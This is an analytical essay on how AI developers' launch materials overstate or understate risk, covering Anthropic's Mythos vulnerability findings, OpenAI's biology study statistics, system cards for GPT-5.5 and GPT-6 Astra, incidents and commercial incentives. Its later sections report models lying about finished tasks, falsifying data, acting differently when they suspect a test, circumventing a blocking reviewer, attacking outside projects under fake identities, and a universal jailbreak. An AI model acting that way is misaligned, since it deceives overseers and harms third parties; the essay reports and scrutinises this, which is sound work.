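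Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard. By 2 November it covered findings of every severity from all Claude models, so its totals are not a direct update of the May figures.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
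| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. Applying that rate to all the candidates would give about 35,800 real flaws, but the firms did not review a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look high or critical in severity, and the model may be more or less reliable about the others. The true total could be anywhere from 6,009, if none of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates are real, to 37,599, if all of them are. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen candidates would narrow that range considerably.

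"Confirmed" is also a broad term here. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the firm judges it real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because it falls outside the threats they plan for. Maintainers may apply a stricter standard, as the curl team did. If 90.6% of Mythos's findings were real by curl's standard, a list of five would contain three or more false alarms less than 1% of the time. Curl may have been unusual, or its maintainers may be harder to convince than the firms.

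Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 disclosed findings straight to maintainers without an outside review, some of them at the maintainers' request, and warns that these may include false positives. Only the other 1,862 went through the firms first, so thousands of confirmed flaws were probably still waiting for Anthropic to report them.

### Why so few patches?

Only 12% of the disclosed findings had a patch by November, but a missing patch doesn't necessarily mean that a finding was false or trivial. Maintainers have to understand a report, write a fix and test it, and many of them are volunteers who were already overloaded. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Stenberg wrote in the spring that curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate. The project refused all vulnerability reports, however serious, throughout July so that its maintainers could rest.

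Many of the reports were also recent. About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counted roughly 2,500 findings in Anthropic's public ledger that had reached maintainers (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). If the ledger was complete, about half of the 5,087 disclosures as of November were only about two months old, still within the 90 days Anthropic normally allows before it publishes a flaw.

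The ledger may have been incomplete, though. Garrity found 202 fixed findings in it, while Anthropic claimed 421 patches on its dashboard at the time. Anthropic also says it may miss some patches, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. The short time since the flaws were reported becomes a weaker explanation for missing patches each month. If most of the flaws that outside firms confirmed and Anthropic reported in spring are still unpatched next year, it will be reasonable to suspect that their maintainers don't consider them important.

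Garrity doubted Anthropic's true-positive rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). That comparison is misleading because Anthropic can withdraw a finding in a moment, while a fix may take months. The 245 withdrawn findings were 9% of the 2,736 in the ledger, so even if all of them were false, the error rate would be close to the 8.6% that Anthropic's figure implied. But maintainers had not yet settled most of the other findings, so the rate could rise.

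### How serious are the flaws?

Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is stronger evidence against Anthropic. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

The public records on Anthropic's dashboard allow a rough check. On 2 November the dashboard listed 95 entries from the CVE system, an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Of these, 10 were rated critical and 42 high, so 55% were serious, close to the maintainers' 51.3%. The list gives one rating per entry and does not name the rater, so it cannot confirm the 91.5%. It also covers only findings that Anthropic has made public, and a few flaws appear twice.

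The May figures fit the same pattern. Even if every flaw that maintainers called serious was one that Claude had also called serious, the maintainers agreed with at most

51.3 ÷ 91.5 ≈ 56%

of Claude's high and critical ratings. The outside firms had upheld 62.4%. The two groups used different samples and had different reasons to be strict or lenient, yet both rejected more than a third of Claude's serious ratings.

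Maintainers have reasons to prefer lower severity ratings, since a high rating means urgent work and can embarrass a project. Stenberg has written that he intends to reject more claimed vulnerabilities that don't hurt any users. But maintainers also know how people use their software, which affects how severe a flaw is. An error that requires two features nobody uses together may look alarming in the code but be almost impossible to trigger in practice. Garrity suspected that Claude was rating flaws with a generic prompt, and regretted that the ledger left out the detailed measures behind each rating, which might have explained the gap.

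### The general release in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, described it as a kind of model that Anthropic had at first considered too dangerous to release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) emphasised that Fable 5 would not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, which an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer instead. Anthropic offered the same model with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5.

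In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus argued that the release showed the danger had been exaggerated, since the world had not ended and within two months the model was no longer considered too dangerous. Marcus called the pattern "Scare, hype, release" and traced it back to GPT-2, some of whose developers went on to found Anthropic. Marcus's first response, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, published in April, had instead credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint".

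Anthropic explained that it had always hoped to release models like Mythos once it had strong enough safeguards, and that it now had them. It added that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious, so they would sometimes block harmless requests. It also ran a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, to test whether people could get around the safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

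The timing looks odd because on 22 May, 18 days before the release, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, since defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Anthropic could probably release Fable 5 because its safeguards gave up much of that precision and blocked cybersecurity work broadly. Anthropic said it was still working on general cybersecurity uses.

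So the June release did not give everyone the ability Anthropic had withheld in April. Anthropic has since given more people access to it, but only after checking them. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, which include Mythos 5.1. Because access is still restricted, neither the June release nor the absence of a disaster shows that the April warning was false. Marcus's reading would be stronger if outsiders found the safeguards easy to defeat and Anthropic kept selling the model anyway.

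### A verdict on each claim

Outside firms have confirmed 6,009 software flaws found by Mythos and other Claude models. Even a high error rate among the unreviewed candidates would not lower that count.

Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws is probably true, but Anthropic had not established it when it made the claim. The evidence in April was 198 reports, and reviewers agreed with Claude's severity ratings less often once they had checked more. By May they had confirmed 1,094 high or critical flaws in open-source software, and the total passes 2,000 unless the unchecked findings hold up far less often than the checked ones. Reviewers will probably still downgrade or reject a third or more of the flaws that Claude rates as serious.

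There is good evidence that Mythos was a large advance over earlier models in carrying out attacks, where the UK institute's results support Anthropic's own. The evidence is weaker for finding flaws, because nobody has published a comparison in which Mythos and its rivals searched the same code with the same budget. Stenberg's experience suggests that the advantage can be small in software that other AI tools have already searched. Any lead Mythos had was also short-lived, since Slashdot reported later in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it in new cybersecurity tests.

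**Too dangerous for general release.** Anthropic had reasonable grounds to withhold the model. It had seen the model build working exploits, and maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. Under the C/L rule, even a modest chance of serious misuse could justify a delay, whether or not the delay was also good marketing. The public evidence showed a danger to weakly defended systems, but it did not support the fear that any criminal could now bring down major infrastructure.

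## How launch materials can understate risk

Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview, but launch materials can also understate a risk. This is harder to notice, because outsiders have little reason to investigate a danger that nobody has announced. A developer can do it without saying anything false, for example by ending a test too early or publishing an accurate result where few people will read it.

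### Tests that stop too early

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. If they make too little effort, a dangerous model gets a low score, and the developer can report in good faith that it fell short of a capability threshold.

One part of elicitation is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of this limit on performance in cybersecurity. The institute estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they could do tasks that take about 14 hours at the same success rate.

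A small token budget cuts off the hardest tasks first, because tasks that take a person longer also take a model more tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could take over the network.

Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones. Among models released over the past year, progress looked about 60% faster when the institute allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A developer that tests every model with the same small budget can therefore underestimate how quickly the danger is growing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting scores across a range of budgets. It also warns that when extra computing doesn't raise a model's score, the cause may be the test's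 design rather than the model's limits.

If a model's score is still rising when the test ends, the developer should present that score as a minimum. A state or a criminal group can pay for 50 million tokens, and tokens keep getting cheaper. But a larger token budget isn't always more realistic. Casual misusers may not pay for that many tokens, and on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

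Safety tests, like GPT-4's bar exam result, can have an unclear comparison group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, notes that some developers claim scores "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise, while others give no human comparison.

### OpenAI's biology study

In January 2024, ten months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of whether GPT-4 could help people plan a biological attack. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat, and graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy out of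 10.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift".

The result depended on a statistical correction. At the usual 5% level, a test of something that has no effect still gives a false alarm one time in 20. Five independent tests give at least one false alarm

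1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

of the time. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of five results must pass a 1% test.

Chan argued that OpenAI should have added the scores for the five stages together and tested the total once, because the stages were parts of one task and OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-4 helped people with the whole task. Marcus similarly argued that the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had an obvious one. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

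Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that each of the five tasks gives z = 1.5, meaning that the group with the model did better by 1.5 standard errors. A 1% test for improvement requires z = 2.33, so all five results fail. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, the combined result is

combined z = (5 × 1.5) ÷ √(5 + 20ρ)

| Correlation between results | Combined z | Chance of a result this high if the model has no effect |
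|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.35 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 2.6% |
| 1 (identical) | 1.50 | 6.7% |

Five modest results can be strong evidence together, but only to the extent that each adds new information. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, the combined result is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. The results in OpenAI's study were probably correlated, because the same people did all five tasks and someone who is good at finding information tends to do well on all of them. Comparing each person's total score accounts for this, so the result in OpenAI's footnote is better evidence than a combination that assumes independence.

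The example does not show how much GPT-4 helped or whether the help was dangerous. A high z means that an effect probably exists, but a very large study can find a high z even when the effect is trivial.

Correlation also weakens one of Marcus's arguments. Marcus pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to five coin flips landing the same way, which has a 1 in 32 chance. If results across tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is roughly 1 in 6. On one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score and only one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five high scorers would still be in its group about 17% of the time, though Marcus called the result eye-opening.

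OpenAI deliberately based each task on a different biological agent so that nobody would learn a complete method. The answers therefore did not add up to one plan, which weakens Chan's description of the five tasks as parts of one, although all five still tested the ability to find dangerous information. OpenAI also compared five measures of performance on five tasks in two groups, and without a correction, those 50 comparisons would produce two or three false alarms on average. The correction makes sense for testing which stages GPT-4 helps with, but not for testing whether it helps overall.

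OpenAI's discussion was more cautious than the headline finding. The company warned that statistical methods of this kind are designed to avoid false positives, while a false negative may be far worse when the question is whether a model is dangerous. It also wrote that GPT-4 might make it easier for experts to find information about biological threats.

The study was too small to support the words "at most". With 25 people in each group, a true improvement of half a standard deviation would be significant at the 5% level about 55% of the time and at the 1% level only about 29% of the time. A nonsignificant result therefore does not show that the effect is small. To set an upper limit, OpenAI needed to report the range of effects consistent with its data.

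OpenAI's conclusion may also have overstated the risk, because the experiment measured access to information and not the ability to create anything (Walsh, 2024). Chan's own summary, that GPT-4 makes it easier for people with some expertise to develop bioweapons, goes too far for the same reason. The experts also used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The study's data suggest that it helped them write somewhat better answers, but do not show whether it would have brought anyone closer to a weapon.

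### Reports that arrive after the model

OpenAI published its biology study in enough detail for critics to reanalyse it, but outsiders can check much less when a developer releases a model without a safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety but had not published a card because the release was experimental. TechCrunch later reported that experts found the card short on detail.

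People were using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reviewers were comparing it with its rivals, before anyone outside Google could read the company's evidence that it was safe. The label "experimental" may lead customers to expect faults, but it doesn't reduce what a malicious user can do with the model. The delay doesn't show that Google's tests were poor or that the model was dangerous, but a reader could easily have mistaken the lack of bad news for a good result.

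### GPT-5.5's unverified safeguards

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April 2026, the same day it released the model. In the introduction, OpenAI promises "our strongest set of safeguards to date". Much further down, it reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that got past the safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. Experts needed six hours to develop it.

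OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

The promise in the introduction may still be true, since safeguards can be stronger than any OpenAI had used before and still fail within six hours. OpenAI also had some evidence that the final version was better: it blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak verified in separate campaigns with outside testers. A new attack by the institute would have been a stronger test, because known methods are easier to block than new ones.

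In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer wrote, "All we have to rely on is OpenAI's word." Hashim accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI could ban suspicious users, but objected that a company had made the final decision about a model with serious abilities and that no outside body could confirm its judgement. In the institute's tests, GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview, which was still restricted.

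A quick retest would also not have shown whether OpenAI's changes worked. Suppose they had achieved nothing and experts could still find a new jailbreak every six hours on average. The experts would find none in a six-hour retest about 37% of the time, and would need about 18 hours to reduce that chance to 5%. A developer that wants outside confirmation has to give testers a working copy of the final safeguards and enough time to attack it.

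The introduction also omits some bad news about GPT-5.5's behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was slightly more prone to misbehaviour than its predecessor, though almost all of it was minor. OpenAI disclosed these findings, but only well past the introduction.

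### "The most aligned model"

Roughly, an aligned model does what its developer and users intend and respects the limits they set. Altman called GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model ever" at its launch in September, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. OpenAI's forum post, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, called it the most aligned model in the world.

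OpenAI had good evidence for a narrower claim, that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, after an automatic reviewer blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs at its highest effort setting, while Astra never did. In another test, when the models met a barrier such as an access restriction, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

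In the system card, OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned. Two points later, it admits that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. A low count of observed misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence that little misbehaviour occurred.

A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo also had only three days for its work. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

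The UK institute's test produced worse results. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%), sometimes using fake identities to win their developers' trust. It still attacked them in two of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might have behaved differently had it believed the targets were real.

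On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Yet at the launch, OpenAI's research vice president Amelia Glaese had told reporters that the company took care to teach Astra "to stay in bounds of what the user intended", according to Axios.

In a post for business customers a week after the launch, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Nothing in Astra's system card supports that claim, and the card's alignment tests compare Astra with other OpenAI models, not with Claude or Gemini. OpenAI had already added a warning to the card on 9 September that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The results support a narrower claim, that Astra behaved better than Sol on most of the behaviours OpenAI tested.

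### Incidents that come out months later

Misbehaviour outside a simulation is stronger evidence, but outsiders may not hear about it until long afterwards. Three incidents from the summer of 2026 show how much the delay can vary.

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents target real people and organisations during the UK institute's tests | 25–28 July | 4 August, when the institute told the public |
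| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | June | September, when the government was told |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site | July | 9 October, in a report by Anthropic |

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. The technical report, which Willison quotes, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as part of an attack on an open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm. On the same day, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation had disclosed incidents.

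Information Age reported in November that Australia's prime minister considered the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described model actions on several real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but stopped giving models live internet access in its internal evaluations. According to Fortune, the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

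A developer may report an incident late because it was slow to notice it, so a long delay does not prove concealment. The institute was studying a small number of tests closely, while a developer has to find a few bad actions among an enormous number of ordinary ones. The police site had marked the false tip as spam, so the recipients had not raised an alarm either. To judge whether a company was slow to notice an incident or slow to admit it, outsiders need to know when its staff found out as well as when the incident happened.

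Delays in disclosing incidents, whatever their cause, make a developer's record look cleaner at launch. If incidents take three months to become public and a developer has used a new model internally for only two, no incidents involving that model will be public at launch, however badly it has behaved. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in early September, more than a month before it disclosed the July incident. That incident involved an older and weaker model, but knowing about it would have helped anyone judging how well Anthropic supervised its agents. A developer could fix this by stating in each system card how many incidents it was still investigating.

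### The model OpenAI held back

Developers don't always present bad test results as acceptable. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

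OpenAI gave up a planned release, which is good evidence that its alignment tests can affect its decisions. Rivals launch new models every few weeks, so this was a bigger sacrifice than adding a caveat to a system card. OpenAI also had to admit that the next version of Astra had fallen short, less than four weeks after advertising the original as the world's most aligned model.

This is still only one case. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited only weeks for a replacement. Outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell below the standard, or whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard if it had been further behind its competitors. The case shows that OpenAI doesn't release every model regardless of the results, but it doesn't show that the models it releases are safe.

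### What the outside indices can catch

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators such as whether they say how they trained a model and tested its risks. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score of 14.

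The researchers had revised the indicators and the group of companies had changed, so the fall in the score is not reliable evidence of growing secrecy. The score measures disclosure, not safety, and a company could score well by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model. We can infer little about the risks of frontier models from IBM's lead, because IBM does not build them.

The AI Safety Index covers risk more directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade companies on their safety practices. The December 2025 edition assessed eight companies on 35 indicators, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C.

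These grades depend on the experts' judgement and the institute's choice of indicators. The experts work mainly from public documents and the companies' survey answers, so they can mark a company down for a missing report but can rarely tell when a published one is wrong. A company that hides its incidents may look better than one that reports them.

Both editions of the index came out before the 2026 launches of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Astra. An up-to-date index would still be a poor guide to a particular launch, because it grades a company's general practices. It could show that a developer often publishes its safety reports late, but readers would still need to read the whole system card to learn that a jailbreak took six hours or that testers never verified the final safeguards.

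## Who gains from overstating or understating risk, and what the law forbids

A developer can have good reasons to exaggerate one danger in a launch announcement and play down another. The announcement reaches customers, investors, possible recruits, regulators, rivals and sometimes courts, and these audiences reward different claims.

### What each audience rewards

Customers pay for ability, which gives developers a reason to make stronger claims about capability. How customers affect claims about risk depends on who would suffer the harm. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files wants to hear that the agent won't delete them, and OpenAI's claim of 89% fewer unintended outcomes appeared in a post for such buyers. A warning that criminals could misuse the model gives the same buyer little reason to worry and makes the model seem powerful. A security firm may want the dangerous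 ability for itself.

Investors pay for future profits, so they reward claims that a technology will change the world, even for the worse. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* recounts the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", an exaggerated account of Meta's power to make people buy things. Shareholders would welcome such a power even though it would alarm the public. But investors also fear lawsuits and product delays, so developers have a reason to describe a danger as large but under control.

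Researchers looking for a job want to work on the strongest models, and many worry about what those models could do. Bold claims about a model's abilities and serious warnings can both attract them, but a company that ignores its own warnings may drive them away.

Regulation changes a developer's incentives to disclose risk. While lawmakers are still deciding what to do, a warning can get the developer a hearing with them. Once a rule exists, admitting a danger can bring extra tests, delays and fines, so the developer has a reason to say less.

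A strong claim may help a company by persuading a smaller competitor's customers to wait, but it also shows larger competitors what is possible. OpenAI began its search for the Navier–Stokes proof after hearing a rumour that someone else had succeeded.

In court, a warning in a launch announcement can show that the company knew about a danger, and a reassurance can show that it misled people. California used both arguments when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" after assuring the public that it kept such tests under constant oversight. The threat of such a suit gives companies a reason to word both warnings and reassurances vaguely.

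A company can therefore face pressure to both overstate and understate risk in the same launch. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and also called it the world's most aligned model. These claims are compatible because the first concerns what the model can do and the second what it tends to do. Together they describe an ideal product, extremely powerful and well behaved, so a company has a commercial reason to exaggerate both.

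### Warnings as advertising

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype", the best-known name for the idea that fear can help sell a technology. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), he welcomed most of the growing criticism of technology but objected to critics who spread a company's message while believing that they oppose it. These critics accept the company's inflated account of what its technology can do, then describe the results as terrible instead of wonderful.

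Vinsel was writing about critics, but AI developers are accused of making frightening claims about their own products, which others then amplify. In his column on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Thomas Friedman imagined every criminal and terrorist organisation being able to hack major infrastructure. Newport quotes the commentator Mo Bitar, who compared Anthropic's launches to Apple's yearly iPhone launches, except that "the product is existential dread".

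Marcus points out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos warning, but the timing is weak evidence that the warning caused the rise. The day before the announcement, news came out that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion about three months later. Investors would have valued the company more highly on that news alone.

The argument also can't show that a warning is false, because a true warning about a powerful model would attract the same attention. But it does give readers a reason to ask for evidence before they repeat a warning.

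Some critics suspect a different motive, regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. They suspect that large developers frighten lawmakers into passing rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. Large developers have tried to shape the rules. Terms.Law (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to endorse SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and that it then backed progressively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. OpenAI preferred that the states converge on one standard. It had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

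Companies also give money to groups that support the officials who enforce these laws. Sludge's *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican attorneys general's association in May. Elon Musk's xAI gave $25,000 to its Democratic counterpart that month, while suing California's attorney general to block an AI transparency law. The xAI donation fits poorly with the claim that AI companies seek regulation to benefit themselves, because xAI was fighting regulation.

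SB 53 itself is a better test, because its text shows which companies it burdens most. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers with less than $500 million in revenue have to file only a simpler report. The heaviest duties therefore fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, the opposite of what we would expect if the simple version of the capture argument were right. The analysis also lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, so supporting the final bill put less money at risk than supporting the earlier version would have.

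Anthropic could still gain from SB 53, because requiring safety reports changes little for a company that already publishes them, while a less careful rival has to hire people and change its practices. That would be a selfish reason to support a sensible rule, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic's warnings are accurate.

### When a bluff pays

The usual reply to the advertising argument is that withholding a model costs money, so a company would do it only if it believed the warning. Whether this is right depends on how much the delay costs. Suppose a developer knows its new model is harmless but considers calling it too dangerous to release, and the publicity would be worth 60 units of money.

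| | Model ready to sell | Model not ready to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the publicity | 60 | 60 |
| Cost of the delay | 100 | 10 |
| Result of bluffing | −40 | +50 |

If the model is ready, the developer loses 40 by bluffing and would do better to sell it. If the model still needs months of work, or the company lacks the computers to run it for millions of customers, most of the delay would have happened anyway. The delay therefore costs only 10, and the bluff earns 50.

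A developer whose model really is dangerous also gains by waiting, because it avoids lawsuits, damage to its reputation and harm to other people. If it values avoiding these at more than 40, it will withhold even a model that is ready to sell. A delay is therefore good evidence of sincerity if the developer loses a lot of money by waiting, but almost no evidence if it loses little.

A reader usually doesn't know whether the model was ready. Let r be the probability that it was, and suppose the reader starts out thinking that the model is 50% likely to be dangerous. Assume, too, that developers always withhold dangerous models and that they bluff whenever it pays. Once a developer has announced a danger and withheld the model, the probability that the danger is real is

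0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − r)) = 1 ÷ (2 − r)

This probability is 91% if the model was 90% likely to be ready, 67% if it was 50% likely, and still 50% if the model was certainly not ready. The assumption about bluffing is cynical, so the real probabilities should be somewhat higher.

The risk of exposure also makes bluffing less attractive. If the developer would lose 100 by getting caught, the bluff that earned 50 leaves it worse off on average once the chance of exposure is above 50%. A developer therefore has more reason to be honest about claims that outsiders can check soon.

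### The dispute over Wiblin's reading of Mythos

Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on major world problems, saw Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview as a costly sacrifice. He argued that the model would probably push Anthropic's annualised revenue "into the hundreds of billions" and that the company had decided this was not worth the risk. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused Wiblin of repeating advertising. It suggested that Mythos might not have been ready for release and that Anthropic wanted to build excitement before selling shares to the public (see the right-hand column of the table above).

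The essay also called Wiblin's revenue figure unexplained. A commenter replied that revenue had tripled in three months and that another tripling would bring it to about $100 billion. At that rate, reaching "hundreds of billions" would take two more triplings, to $90 billion and then $270 billion, or about six more months of the fastest growth Anthropic had ever reported. Wiblin's forecast was an optimistic extrapolation of a real trend.

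A forecast of eventual revenue is also the wrong measure of what the delay cost. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. If an immediate release would have raised annualised revenue from $30 billion to $200 billion overnight, the company gave up about

$170 billion × 63 ÷ 365 ≈ $29 billion

If the release would have raised revenue by only 10%, the lost revenue was about $0.5 billion. A company about to sell shares may consider publicity worth even so large a loss, because a 1% rise in the share price of a company worth $500 billion is worth $5 billion. So the argument from lost revenue doesn't settle the matter unless someone knows what Anthropic could have sold that spring.

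Anthropic's launch plans from before April would show whether it had intended to sell Mythos Preview then, and its records of computing capacity would show whether it could have served the customers. About 50 organisations used the model from the first day, so it clearly worked, but serving them takes much less computing than serving the public. It would also help to know what Anthropic's staff did between April and June. The company's explanation is right if they mostly built and tested safeguards, while the essay's explanation gains support if they mostly made the model cheaper to run.

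Another commenter argued that a bluff would have been "a very weird marketing ploy" because people would soon find out. This is a strong argument that the software flaws were real, since Anthropic had published fingerprints of its secret reports and outside firms later confirmed thousands of findings. It is a weaker argument about the reason for the delay, because a company can make a real discovery and still give the wrong reason for withholding the product.

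Some of the exaggeration came from the retelling. Wiblin wrote that Mythos could turn a Firefox bug into a serious attack 72% of the time. As the essay explains, nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's makers had since fixed, and without them the full success rate in Anthropic's own test was 4.4%.

The public evidence favours Wiblin on the main question. The model existed, outsiders were using it, and Anthropic had made claims that others could soon check, which a bluffer would avoid. But Wiblin had no good basis for saying how much Anthropic gave up. A warning can easily be both sincere and useful to the company, though both sides wrote as if it had to be one or the other.

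### Reasons to keep quiet

A developer writes and interprets its own capability thresholds, and it may have to pay for stronger safeguards if it admits that a model has crossed one. OpenAI faced this conflict of interest in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first model rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without required safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a model with that rating to have safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model.

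OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if the model could also work on its own over long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, only substitutes for one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

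OpenAI announced the High rating, which drew attention to the model's power, but did not find the autonomy that would have required more work. An honest reading of the framework and the tests could have led to the same result. But a company that resolves an ambiguity in its safety rules after building the product has a reason to choose the interpretation that requires less work. OpenAI could have avoided suspicion by clarifying the wording before it tested the model.

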